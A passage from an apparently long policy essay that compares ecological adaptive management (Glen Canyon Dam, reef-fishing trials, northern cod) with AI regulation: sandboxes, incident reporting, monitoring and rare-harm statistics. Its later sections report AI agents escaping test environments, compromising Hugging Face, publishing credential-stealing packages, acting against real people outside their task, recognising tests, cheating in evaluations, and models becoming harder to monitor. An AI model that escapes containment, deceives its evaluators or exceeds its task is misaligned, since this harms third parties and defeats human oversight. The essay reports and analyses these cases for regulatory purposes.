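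Sometimes conservationists oppose the experiment. On the Great Barrier Reef, Australian environmental groups bitterly fought a plan to test what fishing does to the reefs. They wanted fishing banned on more reefs and thought its effects could be worked out with computer models. People who want stricter AI rules are also divided, for example between those most concerned with discrimination and surveillance now and those most concerned with a future catastrophe.

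### Glen Canyon Dam

Since 1963, Glen Canyon Dam, just upstream of the Grand Canyon, has trapped most of the sand that the Colorado River used to carry into the canyon. Without fresh sand and spring floods, the sandbars along the banks wore away. Boaters camp on these sandbars, and native fish shelter in the slack water behind them. The dam also released cold, clear water from deep in its reservoir, Lake Powell. This water suited rainbow trout, an introduced species that now supports a sport fishery, but not the humpback chub, a threatened native fish.

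In 1996 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that operates the dam, released a week-long artificial flood to see whether it would rebuild the sandbars. The flood rebuilt them within days, and a year later Walters cited it as proof that officials have much to gain from dealing openly with uncertainty.

Planners had assumed that sand from the tributaries below the dam would collect on the riverbed for years, until a flood lifted it. Measurements showed that ordinary dam releases carried most of the new sand away within months. The 1996 flood had built many of its beaches with sand from the submerged parts of other sandbars, and much of that sand soon eroded. Operators therefore held the next floods, in 2004 and 2008, after tributaries had delivered large amounts of sand. In 2012 the Interior Department made this a standing protocol, which uses sand deliveries from the Paria River,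 the first large tributary below the dam, to help decide whether to hold a flood, and several floods followed. The program had completed a full cycle of adaptive management, in which a prediction failed, scientists found out why, and the operating rules changed.

The floods did not solve the problem of the native fish. After the spring 2008 flood, young trout survived unusually well, and trout eat young chub and compete with them for food. Walters had warned that minor floods could be enough for the boaters' beaches but wholly inadequate for native fish. It is also hard to tell which changes the management caused. Westgate and colleagues include Glen Canyon among their 13 projects but credit it with only one management action, when a project should ideally have at least two. With one dam and one river there is no control, so scientists compare rival models by how well each explains the river's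 response to a release.

Drought has since reversed the temperature problem. Lake Powell has fallen so far that warm surface water passes through the generators and carries smallmouth bass, a predator of the chub, into the river below. The bass can breed there if the water stays above 60°F. Reclamation can prevent this with what it calls a cool mix flow, which adds cold water from deep in the reservoir. But the deep outlets have no turbines, so that water generates no electricity (Fortune, 2026).

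The Bureau of Reclamation tried cool mix flows in 2024. According to the minutes of an August 2025 meeting (Bureau of Reclamation, 2025), the flows kept all young bass hatched that year from joining the population and allowed time to develop longer-term measures. This is one season on one river, reported by the agency that ran the test, but the result was what its scientists had predicted. According to the same minutes, both the president's and the House's budget proposals could cut the program's funding.

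By May 2026, forecasts showed the river passing 60°F in mid-June. The Washington Times (2026) reported that cool mix flows from June to October would cost about $25 million in replacement power. In August, Reclamation emailed the groups involved that it would not release the water, citing "significant hydropower generation concerns" (Associated Press, *Feds say no Lake Powell cool water releases this year*, 2026). Walton reports that conditions had met the scientific thresholds for releases to benefit the canyon's ecology and recreation, but the administration decided against them (*At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems*, 2026).

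The program's working group could not overrule this because it is a federal advisory committee. Its charter, which the Interior Secretary approved in September 2025, leaves it to advise on the effects of dam operations (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026). The new rules for sharing the Colorado's water do not help much either. Heyn (2026), in *The Colorado River Has a New Plan*, written for the conservation group Grand Canyon Trust, says they leave the canyon facing the same long-term water pressures. On December 2 another conservation group, the Center for Biological Diversity, sued Reclamation and the Fish and Wildlife Service. In *Lawsuit Challenges Failure to Protect Grand Canyon's Imperiled Fish* (2026), it argues that the agencies violated the Endangered Species Act by failing to secure protection for the chub in the new operating plan.

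Reclamation's refusal does not contradict the science. The electricity matters to the people who pay for it, and data on bass cannot determine how many dollars a native fish is worth. But the Interior Department accepted in 2024 that cool water was worth the cost to protect the chub, then dropped the measure in 2026 although the evidence for it had, if anything, improved. Twenty years of good work on sand did not give the program the power to make its sponsors keep a measure they found too expensive.

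### How far the verdict holds

Strict definitions make failure look more common. Walters uses "adaptive management" and "experimental management" as synonyms, so a program that updates rival models without deliberately varying its policy does not count. By that standard the duck-hunting program fails, although Williams and Brown count it as a success. In Walters's own count, 7 of 25 programs ran a large experiment, but only 2 ran one with controls and replication. The second standard is severe for a river with no comparable counterpart, and Walters argues in the same paper that a before-and-after comparison can be enough if there is a good model of what would have happened otherwise. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, classes the method as a quasi-experiment for this reason, between laboratory work and trial and error.

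Loose definitions distort the record in the other direction. Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai note in *Deconstructing Adaptive Management* that many programs promoted as adaptive appear to lack the method's essential characteristics. The failure of a program that never wrote down a hypothesis is weak evidence about programs that did.

*Adaptive management: where are we now?* (Rist, Campbell and Frost, 2013), a review of 187 papers from 2009, gives the best evidence for a milder view. Only 15 papers reported applying the method, two of them in simulations. On average, the 15 included fewer than five of the eight components in the original concept. Nine reported success, one reported failure and five reported neither. None compared the results with what another approach would have achieved, so the nine reports of success are the project teams' own opinions.

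Self-reporting affects the pessimistic counts as well. Walters was judging projects he had helped to plan, and he attributes the failures mostly to other people's caution and ambition. Still, he had reason to present his own method in a good light, so his admission that it was rarely put into practice is credible. Published studies probably err toward success, because few people write up a project that failed. Westgate and colleagues found no article that blamed the burden of monitoring for ending a project, and they doubt that such articles often get written. They also missed government reports, which may explain why they found no fisheries projects even though fisheries scientists invented adaptive management.

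Defenders of adaptive management mostly accept how many programs failed but dispute why. Rist and colleagues argue that high costs, unsupportive institutions and conflict among stakeholders obstruct every kind of environmental management, and that nobody has compared the costs of adaptive and conventional management. Westgate and colleagues say that no other approach is clearly better, and that trial and error looks superior only because it hides the uncertainty. These arguments remove some of the blame from the method, but it is still hard to use. It needs more monitoring and candor than ordinary management, so it suffers more when agencies provide neither.

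*Managing Science/Management Partnerships*, a 1998 reply to Walters, welcomed the discussion of problems that practitioners had seldom written about and expected it to lead to more adaptive management. Jones and Hansen, in *Making Adaptive Management Work*, are also optimistic, because managers are nearly always uncertain and would make better choices if they were less so. That is a good reason to want adaptive management, but Walters never doubted it, and he has continued to support the method. In a comment in Sustainable Fisheries UW's *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, he says it is unsurprising that an experiment run with the people affected did very well. He contrasts it with California's marine protected areas, where many people helped choose the sites but few were willing to commit to the monitoring.

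Johnson and Pine would prevent many of the failures by screening problems before anyone calls a program adaptive. Their questions largely match Williams and Brown's conditions for using the method, but they also ask whether the agency has the legal authority to act and whether the parties can agree on objectives. If any answer is no, the agency should use another method. They also exclude problems where the uncertainty is "deep", meaning that people don't know what they don't know. This is narrower than Lempert, Popper and Bankes's definition, which also covers cases where experts hold firm but conflicting models. Adaptive management suits those cases well, as the Delaware Bay program showed when it turned each side's theory into a model, but it does not help with an outcome that nobody has thought to model.

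## Treating regulation as an experiment

As Walters found, few adaptive management programs ever ran a well-controlled experiment. In AI policy, the nearest thing to an experiment is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited arrangement in which firms test products under relaxed or adjusted rules. Whether a sandbox, or any other trial of a policy, can show what the policy does depends on five requirements:

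- Separate units. The agency applies the policy to places, firms or periods that barely affect one another. If a ban on one reef sends the boats to the next reef, the comparison exaggerates the ban's benefit.
- Controls. Similar units keep the old policy over the same period and show what would have happened anyway.
- Replication. Several units get each policy, so that one odd unit cannot decide the result.
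- A measurable outcome. The agency names it in advance, can measure it equally well in both groups, and can expect it to respond before the trial ends.
- Tolerable failures. If the policy turns out badly, the damage is small enough to accept and the agency can stop it.

For replication, the number of units matters more than the number of people in them. Pupils in one class share a teacher, so their test scores are correlated. With m pupils in each class and a correlation of ρ between their scores, statisticians estimate the effective sample size by dividing the number of pupils by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.15, a trial with 1,000 pupils in 40 classes of 25 gives as much information as 1,000 / 4.6 ≈ 217 independent pupils. Similarly, a government that tries out a rule in one city of three million people gets something closer to a single observation.

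Randomly choosing which units get the new policy is the best protection against hidden differences between the units that get it and those that don't. An agency that cannot randomize should at least measure both groups before the policy starts.

### Opening and closing reefs in Australia

In 1988, researchers proposed an experiment on how fishing affects the Great Barrier Reef. Some Australian environmental groups fought it, and it went ahead in 1997 only after the federal parliament amended the reef's zoning plans. Regulators who want to apply different AI rules to similar firms would probably need the same kind of legal authority.

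Mapstone, Davies and colleagues (2004), in *The Effects of Line Fishing on the Great Barrier Reef*, report the results up to 2000. They worked on 24 reefs in four clusters, near Lizard Island in the north and then, going south, off Townsville, off Mackay and around Storm Cay. Each cluster had six reefs:

| Reefs in each cluster | Status before the experiment | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
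| Two | Closed to fishing for 10 to 12 years | Nothing (controls) |
| Two | Closed to fishing for 10 to 12 years | Opened one for a year from March 1997 and the other for a year from March 1999, then closed them again |
| Two | Open to fishing | Encouraged extra fishing on one in each of the same years, then closed it for five years |

Every spring from 1995, divers counted fish on each reef, and a chartered commercial crew fished the reef for a day with standard lines, hooks and bait while researchers kept records. The main target species was coral trout. The first two years of surveys provided a baseline.

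The control reefs helped separate the effect of fishing from other causes of decline. In March 1997, just as the first reefs were due to open, Cyclone Justin, a storm about 1,000 kilometers across, sat off the coast, and an El Niño began soon afterward. Divers then counted far fewer legal-size coral trout in the two southern clusters, on both the control reefs and the newly opened ones. The numbers fell significantly further on the opened reefs, and that extra decline is a better estimate of the effect of fishing than the whole decline, which a simple before-and-after comparison would have used. Partly because of the cyclone, the researchers postponed the second round of openings by a year.

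The experiment also showed that closing reefs protected their fish despite some poaching, which surveys alone could not establish. At the start, the closed reefs had more coral trout than the open ones, and the fish were larger and older, but planners may have closed reefs that were already rich in fish or that few people used. When the researchers opened some of the closed reefs, catch rates there fell within a year to about the level of the reefs that had always been open. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority's later assessment, *Coral trout*, also reports more and larger fish on closed reefs, and adds that these reefs supply young fish to the fished ones.

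The evidence for this result was convincing off Mackay and around Storm Cay, weaker off Townsville and absent near Lizard Island, where hardly any boats came. In the first two weeks after the 1997 openings, observers recorded 12 kilograms of coral trout caught near Lizard Island and 2,587 kilograms around Storm Cay. If the agency had run only a pilot near Lizard Island, it might have concluded that opening reefs does no harm.

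One treatment largely failed because fishers would not fish harder on reefs that were already open just so managers could learn from it, and Mapstone and colleagues judged that paying them enough to do so would have been too expensive. The commercial catch was also hard to measure because logbooks recorded it by map square. Some squares held both open and closed reefs, so the researchers had to assume how much of the catch came from each.

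The experiment risked little damage. It opened eight closed reefs, out of thousands on the Great Barrier Reef, for one year each. An international panel reviewed the first round before the second began, and the researchers could spot early signs of damage in their own surveys.

### How a regulatory sandbox works

British financial regulators opened the first sandbox in 2016, for new financial technology. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had some version of it, according to the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*. The EU's AI Act obliges every member state to set up or join at least one for AI. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 58*, a firm goes through these steps:

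1. It applies, and the national authority answers within three months, using published criteria.
2. The firm and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, methods and time limit.
3. The firm develops and tests its system under supervision. If it tests on real users, the two sides first agree on safeguards.
4. The trial ends, although the authority may extend it, and an exit report records the results. The firm can use what it learned to show that its product meets the Act's requirements.

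Small firms normally take part free of charge.

The national sandboxes are late. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points to the difficulty of building the authorities' capacity, coordinating them, and attracting firms. According to Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Ahern found that only Spain's sandbox was running in August 2025 and that 16 states had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority used the experience to write compliance guidelines. An amendment has moved the deadline for the national sandboxes from August 2, 2026 to August 2, 2027. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the amendment also lets the EU's AI Office open its own sandbox, with priority for smaller firms.

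The evidence for sandboxes comes mostly from finance. Marcelin cites studies suggesting that sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment in financial technology. These effects benefit the firms, but they don't show that customers were better off or that the rules the sandboxes relaxed had been unnecessary. The investment figures are also hard to interpret because regulators choose which firms to admit. Those firms may have been the most promising anyway, and investors may treat admission as a sign of quality.

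An EU sandbox tests whether a product can comply with the AI Act, rather than testing a rule as the reef experiment did, and Article 58 does not call for a comparison group. Regulators can still learn which requirements firms misunderstand, as Spain apparently did. They will find it harder to learn whether a requirement prevents harm, because they would have to compare similar products with and without it. Marcelin also warns that firms may choose the country with the least strict sandbox. If they do, a comparison between countries would partly reflect differences between the firms each one attracted.

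The law requires little of the evidence to be made public. The Europalov version of the Commission's implementing rules calls for "a wide dissemination of the outcomes for regulatory learning purposes". But under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, an authority can publish an exit report only if the firm agrees, and even the Commission needs the firm's consent to read it. Firms with embarrassing results have a reason to refuse, so the published reports will probably look better than the full set.

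### The SANDBOX Act in the United States

Senator Ted Cruz's proposed *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would go further by letting a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal agency rules for an AI product. The company would list the rules, the expected benefits and the foreseeable risks. The office would pass the application to the agencies responsible, which would have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more. If an agency did not answer, the office would presume it had no objection. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the office's director, who could grant the waiver anyway.

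A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The company would have to report any harm to consumers within 72 hours, and consumers would keep their right to sue for damages. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it in September 2025, and as of May 2026 LegisLetter's *S. 2750* listed no later action.

Supporters such as the chip designer Arm expect the waiver process to reduce uncertainty that slows innovation, according to Arm's statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework*. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* links the bill to a light-touch approach that would speed up American development and keep China from taking the lead. Cruz insists that a sandbox "is not a free pass", according to Biometric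 Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*, which also quotes an advocacy group that objects to automatic approval after 90 days and to the White House's power to overrule agencies. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, sees the bill as both a way to experiment with policy and part of a broader movement to remove constraints on AI.

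As it stands, the bill would mostly create exemptions. Its stated purposes are AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation, and do not include finding out which rules work. It does not require a control group, and companies would write the reports on their own risks and benefits. Each year the director would tell Congress which rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. The bill would provide better public evidence than the EU's version in one respect, since Congress would get a yearly account of the harm to the public and the name of every company with a waiver.

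A safe record under a regulatory waiver can be weak evidence of safety. Suppose a company serves 10,000 customers under a waiver and none of them is harmed. By the usual statistical rule, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of customers, or 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 3,000 people would be harmed among ten million customers. Without a comparison group, nobody would know how many of them the old rule would have protected.

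Congress could fix much of this with little downside. When many companies want the same rule waived, the office could use a lottery to decide which start now and which start a year later. During that year, both groups would report incidents on the same form, and the office would publish the comparison regardless of the result. The director would also have to recommend keeping or tightening a rule if the companies still under it had done less harm. The sandbox would then produce public evidence about the rule, and the companies that waited would lose only a year.

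### The case for a hard limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo offer a theoretical argument for one kind of sandbox. They study a regulator and a firm developing a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. Development cannot be undone. Both start with the same estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful. The firm learns more as it develops the technology, but the regulator cannot see what it learns, or even whether it is learning anything. Given the same beliefs, the firm also wants to take development at least as far as the regulator does, for instance because other people would bear part of the harm.

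The regulator can tax or subsidize development in any pattern. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the pattern that does best when the firm's learning goes as badly as possible for the regulator. They find that the regulator should charge an upfront fee, impose no further tax up to a fixed limit, and allow no development beyond it.

Below the limit, the regulator can leave the decision to stop with the firm. The firm is keener to continue, so if bad news makes it stop, the regulator would want to stop too. A tax on every step would make the firm's decision a less reliable signal. Above the limit, good news may make the firm just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator, knowing the same facts, would stop.

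An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone being careless. Suppose both sides are 80 percent sure the technology is safe, and that a harmful technology has a 10 percent chance of revealing itself through an accident each year. After five years without an accident, Bayes' rule raises their confidence to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.87. Suppose also that the next step is worth 1 to the firm and 1 to the public if the technology is safe, but that the firm loses 3 and the public loses 20 if it is not. The firm expects to gain 0.87 − 0.13 × 3 ≈ 0.5 and goes ahead, while the public expects to lose about 1.7. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if regulation sets no hard limit and relies, for example, on a steady tax on each step, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. They think this pattern arises naturally with technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because every year without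 a disaster makes people more confident.

The theorem justifies a limit but does not determine where to set it, which depends on the regulator's own estimate of the danger. The model has only one firm, so it leaves out races between competitors, and it does not consider making firms pay for harm afterward. It also assumes that the regulator can measure development and enforce the limit. Planning for the worst case may be too cautious where the possible harm is modest. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a regulator that can also learn should move the limit, but only when its own beliefs change. Raising the limit because the firm had become more confident would bring back the original problem. The regulator therefore needs its own evidence, which for some uses of AI can come from an ordinary randomized trial.

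### Randomized trials of AI tutors

Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported results in 2026. In Sierra Leone, Google DeepMind (2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there (*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*). That would move an average student to about the 60th percentile, and stronger students gained most. In 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found that Khan Academy produced similarly small gains with or without an AI tutor, which students seldom used (*One Click Away*). At a US university, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 36th percentile (*The Effects of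 Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*).

Trials like these can meet all the requirements. Classes are fairly separate, schools already measure the outcome, and there are plenty of classes to compare. The failure in the university trial was also tolerable. Some students got worse grades, which matters to them, but the university can withdraw the tutor next term. Without a control group, it might have kept assuming that the tutor helped.

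The differing results are harder to interpret. The trials used different products with students of different ages, and teachers led the sessions only in Sierra Leone, so these three trials can't show which difference mattered. Google also has an interest in its own product doing well. The Tennessee result shows what happens when a state government pays for a tutor that students are free to ignore. It is much weaker evidence about students who use the tutor every day.

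These trials tested products, but a regulator could test a rule the same way. An education ministry considering whether to require teachers to lead all AI tutoring could impose the requirement in 60 randomly chosen schools, leave another 60 free to choose, and compare their test scores after a year. Because results vary so much from place to place, the ministry should repeat the trial in more than one region before making the rule national.

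### AI questions that experiments cannot answer

Rules on training frontier models do not meet the requirement of replication, because only a handful of companies train such models and they differ in size, methods and safety practices. If a regulator imposed a strict rule on two of them but not on two others, it could not separate the effect of the rule from the differences between the companies. It could, however, randomize smaller decisions, such as which model updates get an extra outside review, and learn whether the reviews find faults that the company missed.

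Many AI harms also cross borders. If one country bans publishing the weights of a powerful model, which let anyone run it, criminals there can download a similar model from abroad. Comparing cybercrime in the two countries would make the ban look useless, even if a ban in both would have worked. Comparing states with different laws is more informative for local uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants.

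Other harms are too rare to measure in a pilot. Suppose a rule halves a harm that would otherwise affect one user in 100,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, a trial would need about 4.7 million users in each group and would have to count every case. The largest chatbot companies have enough users, but a sandbox of a dozen firms probably would not. Slow harms are also hard to test. A regulator that wanted to know whether AI tools stop young workers from learning their trade might wait five years for an answer, and by then the tools in the trial would be obsolete.

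Catastrophic risks do not meet the requirement that failure be tolerable. No government could let half of its developers drop their safeguards against biological weapons to see whether an attack follows, because the harm would be irreversible. Even if no attack followed, the trial would provide little evidence about whether the safeguards mattered. An attack might be unlikely in any given year even without them, so a few years without one would be likely either way.

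## Monitoring: what regulators can and cannot observe

Regulators who cannot run experiments can still monitor outcomes, but their measurements may be wrong for years before anyone notices. In the 1980s, Canadian scientists surveyed the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador every year but overestimated the stock until shortly before it collapsed, partly because they relied on data from the fishing fleet.

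### How the cod estimates went wrong

Fisheries scientists often judge the size of a stock by catch per unit of effort, such as the tonnes a boat catches in a day of trawling. They assume that

catch per day = q × N

where N is the size of the stock and q is the share of it that one boat takes in a day. If q stays fixed, the catch per day halves when the stock halves. But if better boats and sonar double q while the stock halves, the catch per day does not change at all.

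q can also rise when fish bunch together. Suppose 100 squares of sea each hold 1,000 tonnes of cod, and overfishing leaves cod in only 40 of them, still at 1,000 tonnes each. Skippers who can find those 40 squares catch as much per day as before, although 60 percent of the fish are gone. The average catch of a research vessel that trawls all 100 squares would fall by 60 percent.

The Canadian assessors had both kinds of data, commercial catch rates and research surveys. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (Baird, Bishop and Murphy, 1991), in which government scientists describe their own error, reports that the commercial catch rate more than tripled from 1978 to 1985. The scientists later attributed part of the rise to a more efficient fleet. The surveys always pointed to a smaller stock. The assessors usually settled on a figure about midway between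 the two, with no justification for that weighting. A midpoint keeps half of the error, so if the surveys had correctly shown 1 million tonnes and the catch rates had implied 2 million, the estimate would have been 50 percent too high.

In 1986 the survey found far more cod than in the previous two years, a result more in line with the catch rates. The assessors accepted the high figure and discounted the low ones, partly because unusually cold water might have kept cod out of the survey's reach in 1984 and 1985. In 1987 they estimated the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes, and the government allowed a catch of 266,000 tonnes for 1988. By 1990 they had concluded that the 1986 stock was only about 60 percent of what they had thought.

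The scientists had found most of the mistake by early 1989, when their usual fishing rate implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes. The government set the 1989 quota at 235,000 tonnes, which the scientists expected to keep the stock about the same size. It closed the fishery in 1992. About 30,000 people lost their jobs, according to *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026).

Scientists disagree about how much the fleet's data mattered. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* reports a re-estimate of the stock from the surveys alone. The catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but the researchers found no evidence that a wrong assumption about how catch rates follow abundance contributed significantly to the collapse. That weakens the bunching explanation for this stock. Walters maintains that trends in catch per effort generally tend to overestimate abundance,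 and that adding other data, such as the ages of the fish, does not correct this. The sea had also turned extremely cold, and capelin, the cod's main prey, collapsed in 1991. The bad indicator probably delayed the response by several years, but it did not cause the collapse on its own, and the 1989 quota came after the scientists had corrected themselves.

### The disputed recovery

Ottawa lifted the moratorium in 2024. In July 2026, the Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimated the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a 70 percent chance that it is in what the fisheries department calls the healthy zone. The fishers' union, FFAW-Unifor (2026), had welcomed the result in April because harvesters had reported strong rebuilding for years.

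In June the government raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) gives the total harvest rate as 12 percent. Tyler Eddy, a scientist at Memorial University whom Forward interviewed, does not expect the quota to harm the stock and cites about 20 percent as the usual limit for sustainable fishing.

Critics object first to the benchmarks. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod Fishery Recovery* notes that in 2023 the department lowered the threshold for a critically depleted stock from about 790,000 tonnes to 260,000. By the old threshold, this year's stock would still be critical. Oceans North's *New DFO definitions don't mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) makes the same objection to last year's change to the upper benchmark. The department derives both benchmarks from its estimate of how large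 a stock the sea can now support, which it has lowered. The Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat acknowledges that the stock's status has improved more than the quantity of fish alone would justify.

But Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) goes too far in denying any meaningful increase in the number of cod. Government scientists estimate that the spawning stock has grown by about 60 percent since 2024, although the 2025 survey was incomplete.

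The second objection, which concerns the data, is stronger. Scientists tag cod and ask fishers to return the tags, which helps them estimate how many fish people catch. Reported catches more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, but tag returns did not rise. The tags therefore implied lighter fishing than the catch records and surveys did, and the stock estimates kept shifting as new data came in. For the 2026 assessment, the scientists stabilized the estimates by leaving out all tagging data since 2020. Nobody yet knows why returns did not rise, but fishers may be sending back a smaller share of the tags.

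The missing tags also affect estimates of the recreational catch, which the department does not measure directly. It used to estimate that catch from tag returns, at about 1,900 tonnes a year, but has published no estimate for the years since 2020. Oceans North (2026) notes that the government has meanwhile expanded the recreational season to seven days a week. The group wanted all catches held at last year's authorized 42,867 tonnes until the stock had grown for longer. The government projects that doubling that amount would raise the stock's chance of falling back into the critical zone by 2029 from 3 to 8 percent. The new quota therefore looks fairly safe if the model is right, but the department raised it just as one of its main checks on the model failed.

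### What AI regulators can observe

With both catch rates and tag returns, the people whom the government regulates also produce the measurement, and changes in their behavior alter what it means. This requires no dishonesty, since skippers who buy better sonar are only trying to catch fish. AI regulators are in a similar position, because they depend on AI companies for most of what they know:

| Indicator | Who supplies it | How fast | How it can mislead |
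|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests | The company that wants to release the model | Around the time of release | The company chooses the tests and may publish only some results |
| Outside evaluations | Government institutes and specialist groups, usually with access that the company grants | Days to months | Testers have limited time, and a test may not resemble real use |
| Incident reports | Usually the company involved, sometimes victims or journalists | Days to months after the event | An unreported incident looks the same as no incident |
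| Usage data | The company | Continuously for the company, occasionally for regulators | Each company defines its own measures |

A company that tests its model more thoroughly will find more faults, so a careful developer can look worse than a careless one. And once engineers have fixed every fault a test finds, a clean score is weak evidence about faults the test doesn't cover.

Outside evaluators are the closest equivalent to the research vessel. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But in August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, which was outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its security, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October (*Building a more secure environment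 for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). During such a pause, a country that relies on one institute gets no new results from the highest-risk tests.

Some models also show signs of recognizing tests, which makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior in use. The problem extends beyond testing. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterward. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's finding that frontier models are getting harder to oversee. Many of the properties that help people catch a model's misbehavior are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected.

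If this continues, counts of detected misbehavior could become as misleading as the cod fleet's catch rates. Suppose monitors catch 80 percent of 100 incidents one year and 40 percent of 150 incidents the next. The count falls from 80 to 60 while the true number rises by half. AISI treated its count of cheating attempts in an earlier evaluation as a lower bound for this reason. Regulators would need to know what share of incidents monitors miss before they could draw conclusions from the trend.

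Usage data can be hard to compare across companies. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, reports company figures from a letter that AISI sent to the British prime minister in November. OpenAI said that each of its researchers now directs almost six eight-hour days of AI agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic said that AI models lead 26 percent of its research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Both figures bear on how fast AI is speeding up its own development, but the first counts hours and the second counts a share of projects or tasks. Each company also has reasons to report high numbers to impress investors and low ones to reassure regulators.

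### Which incidents companies must report

Incident reports could correct some of these errors, because they describe what happened outside the laboratory. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, companies that sell high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, in most cases within 15 days. The Act's original timetable starts this duty on August 2, 2026. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

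- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 separately requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission (2025) left this duty out of its draft guidance on Article 73. The Act does not define "serious incident" separately for models, and models can cause problems that the list above does not clearly cover.

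LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* illustrates the gap with three cases from 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

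LawAI's lawyers see two reasons why a company might think it need not report. First, "property" in this context seems to mean physical objects, so a cyberattack that breaks nothing physical may not count. The Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches but do not bind companies or courts. Second, the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the incident probably fell under the Act because a model that OpenAI released in July also took part. An attack by unreleased models alone might go unreported.

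The lawyers think a court could read the Act broadly enough to close both gaps, and they want the AI Office to say so in its guidelines. They also suggest protecting reporting companies from sanctions, as aviation regulators do. This would address the incentive problem too, because without protection a company that reports every incident looks more dangerous than one that reports none.

California's frontier law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, uses narrower categories. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. LawAI counts four kinds:

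- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that causes death or injury
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A foreign government could therefore steal a model's weights without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt. The fourth category does not require harm, but it depends on a judgment that developers cannot make with confidence. The developer has to report only the date, a brief account of what happened, why the event counts as a critical safety incident, and whether the company was using the model internally. The law does not let the state demand a follow-up.

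Large developers must also send quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries cover only the assessments a company chooses to make, so a company that does fewer assessments has less to report. LawAI recommends listing events that anyone can recognize, such as a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, and requiring a report of each one whether or not it causes harm. The state could make this change soon, because the governor has ordered officials to propose amendments to the law.

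### The arithmetic of rare harms

Even complete and honest data support only limited conclusions about rare harms. Suppose a developer runs n independent trials of a model and sees no incident. If the true rate of incidents were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

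The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the developer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without an incident. A single incident would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

The formula assumes that trials are independent, which repeated tests rarely are. If the developer ran 300 scenarios 100 times each, and results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.15, the 30,000 trials would be equivalent to only about 1,900 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise to roughly 1 in 630. The formula also assumes that monitors catch every incident. If they caught half, the developer would need 60,000 trials for the same bound. Running more trials does not help if the model behaves differently in tests than in use.

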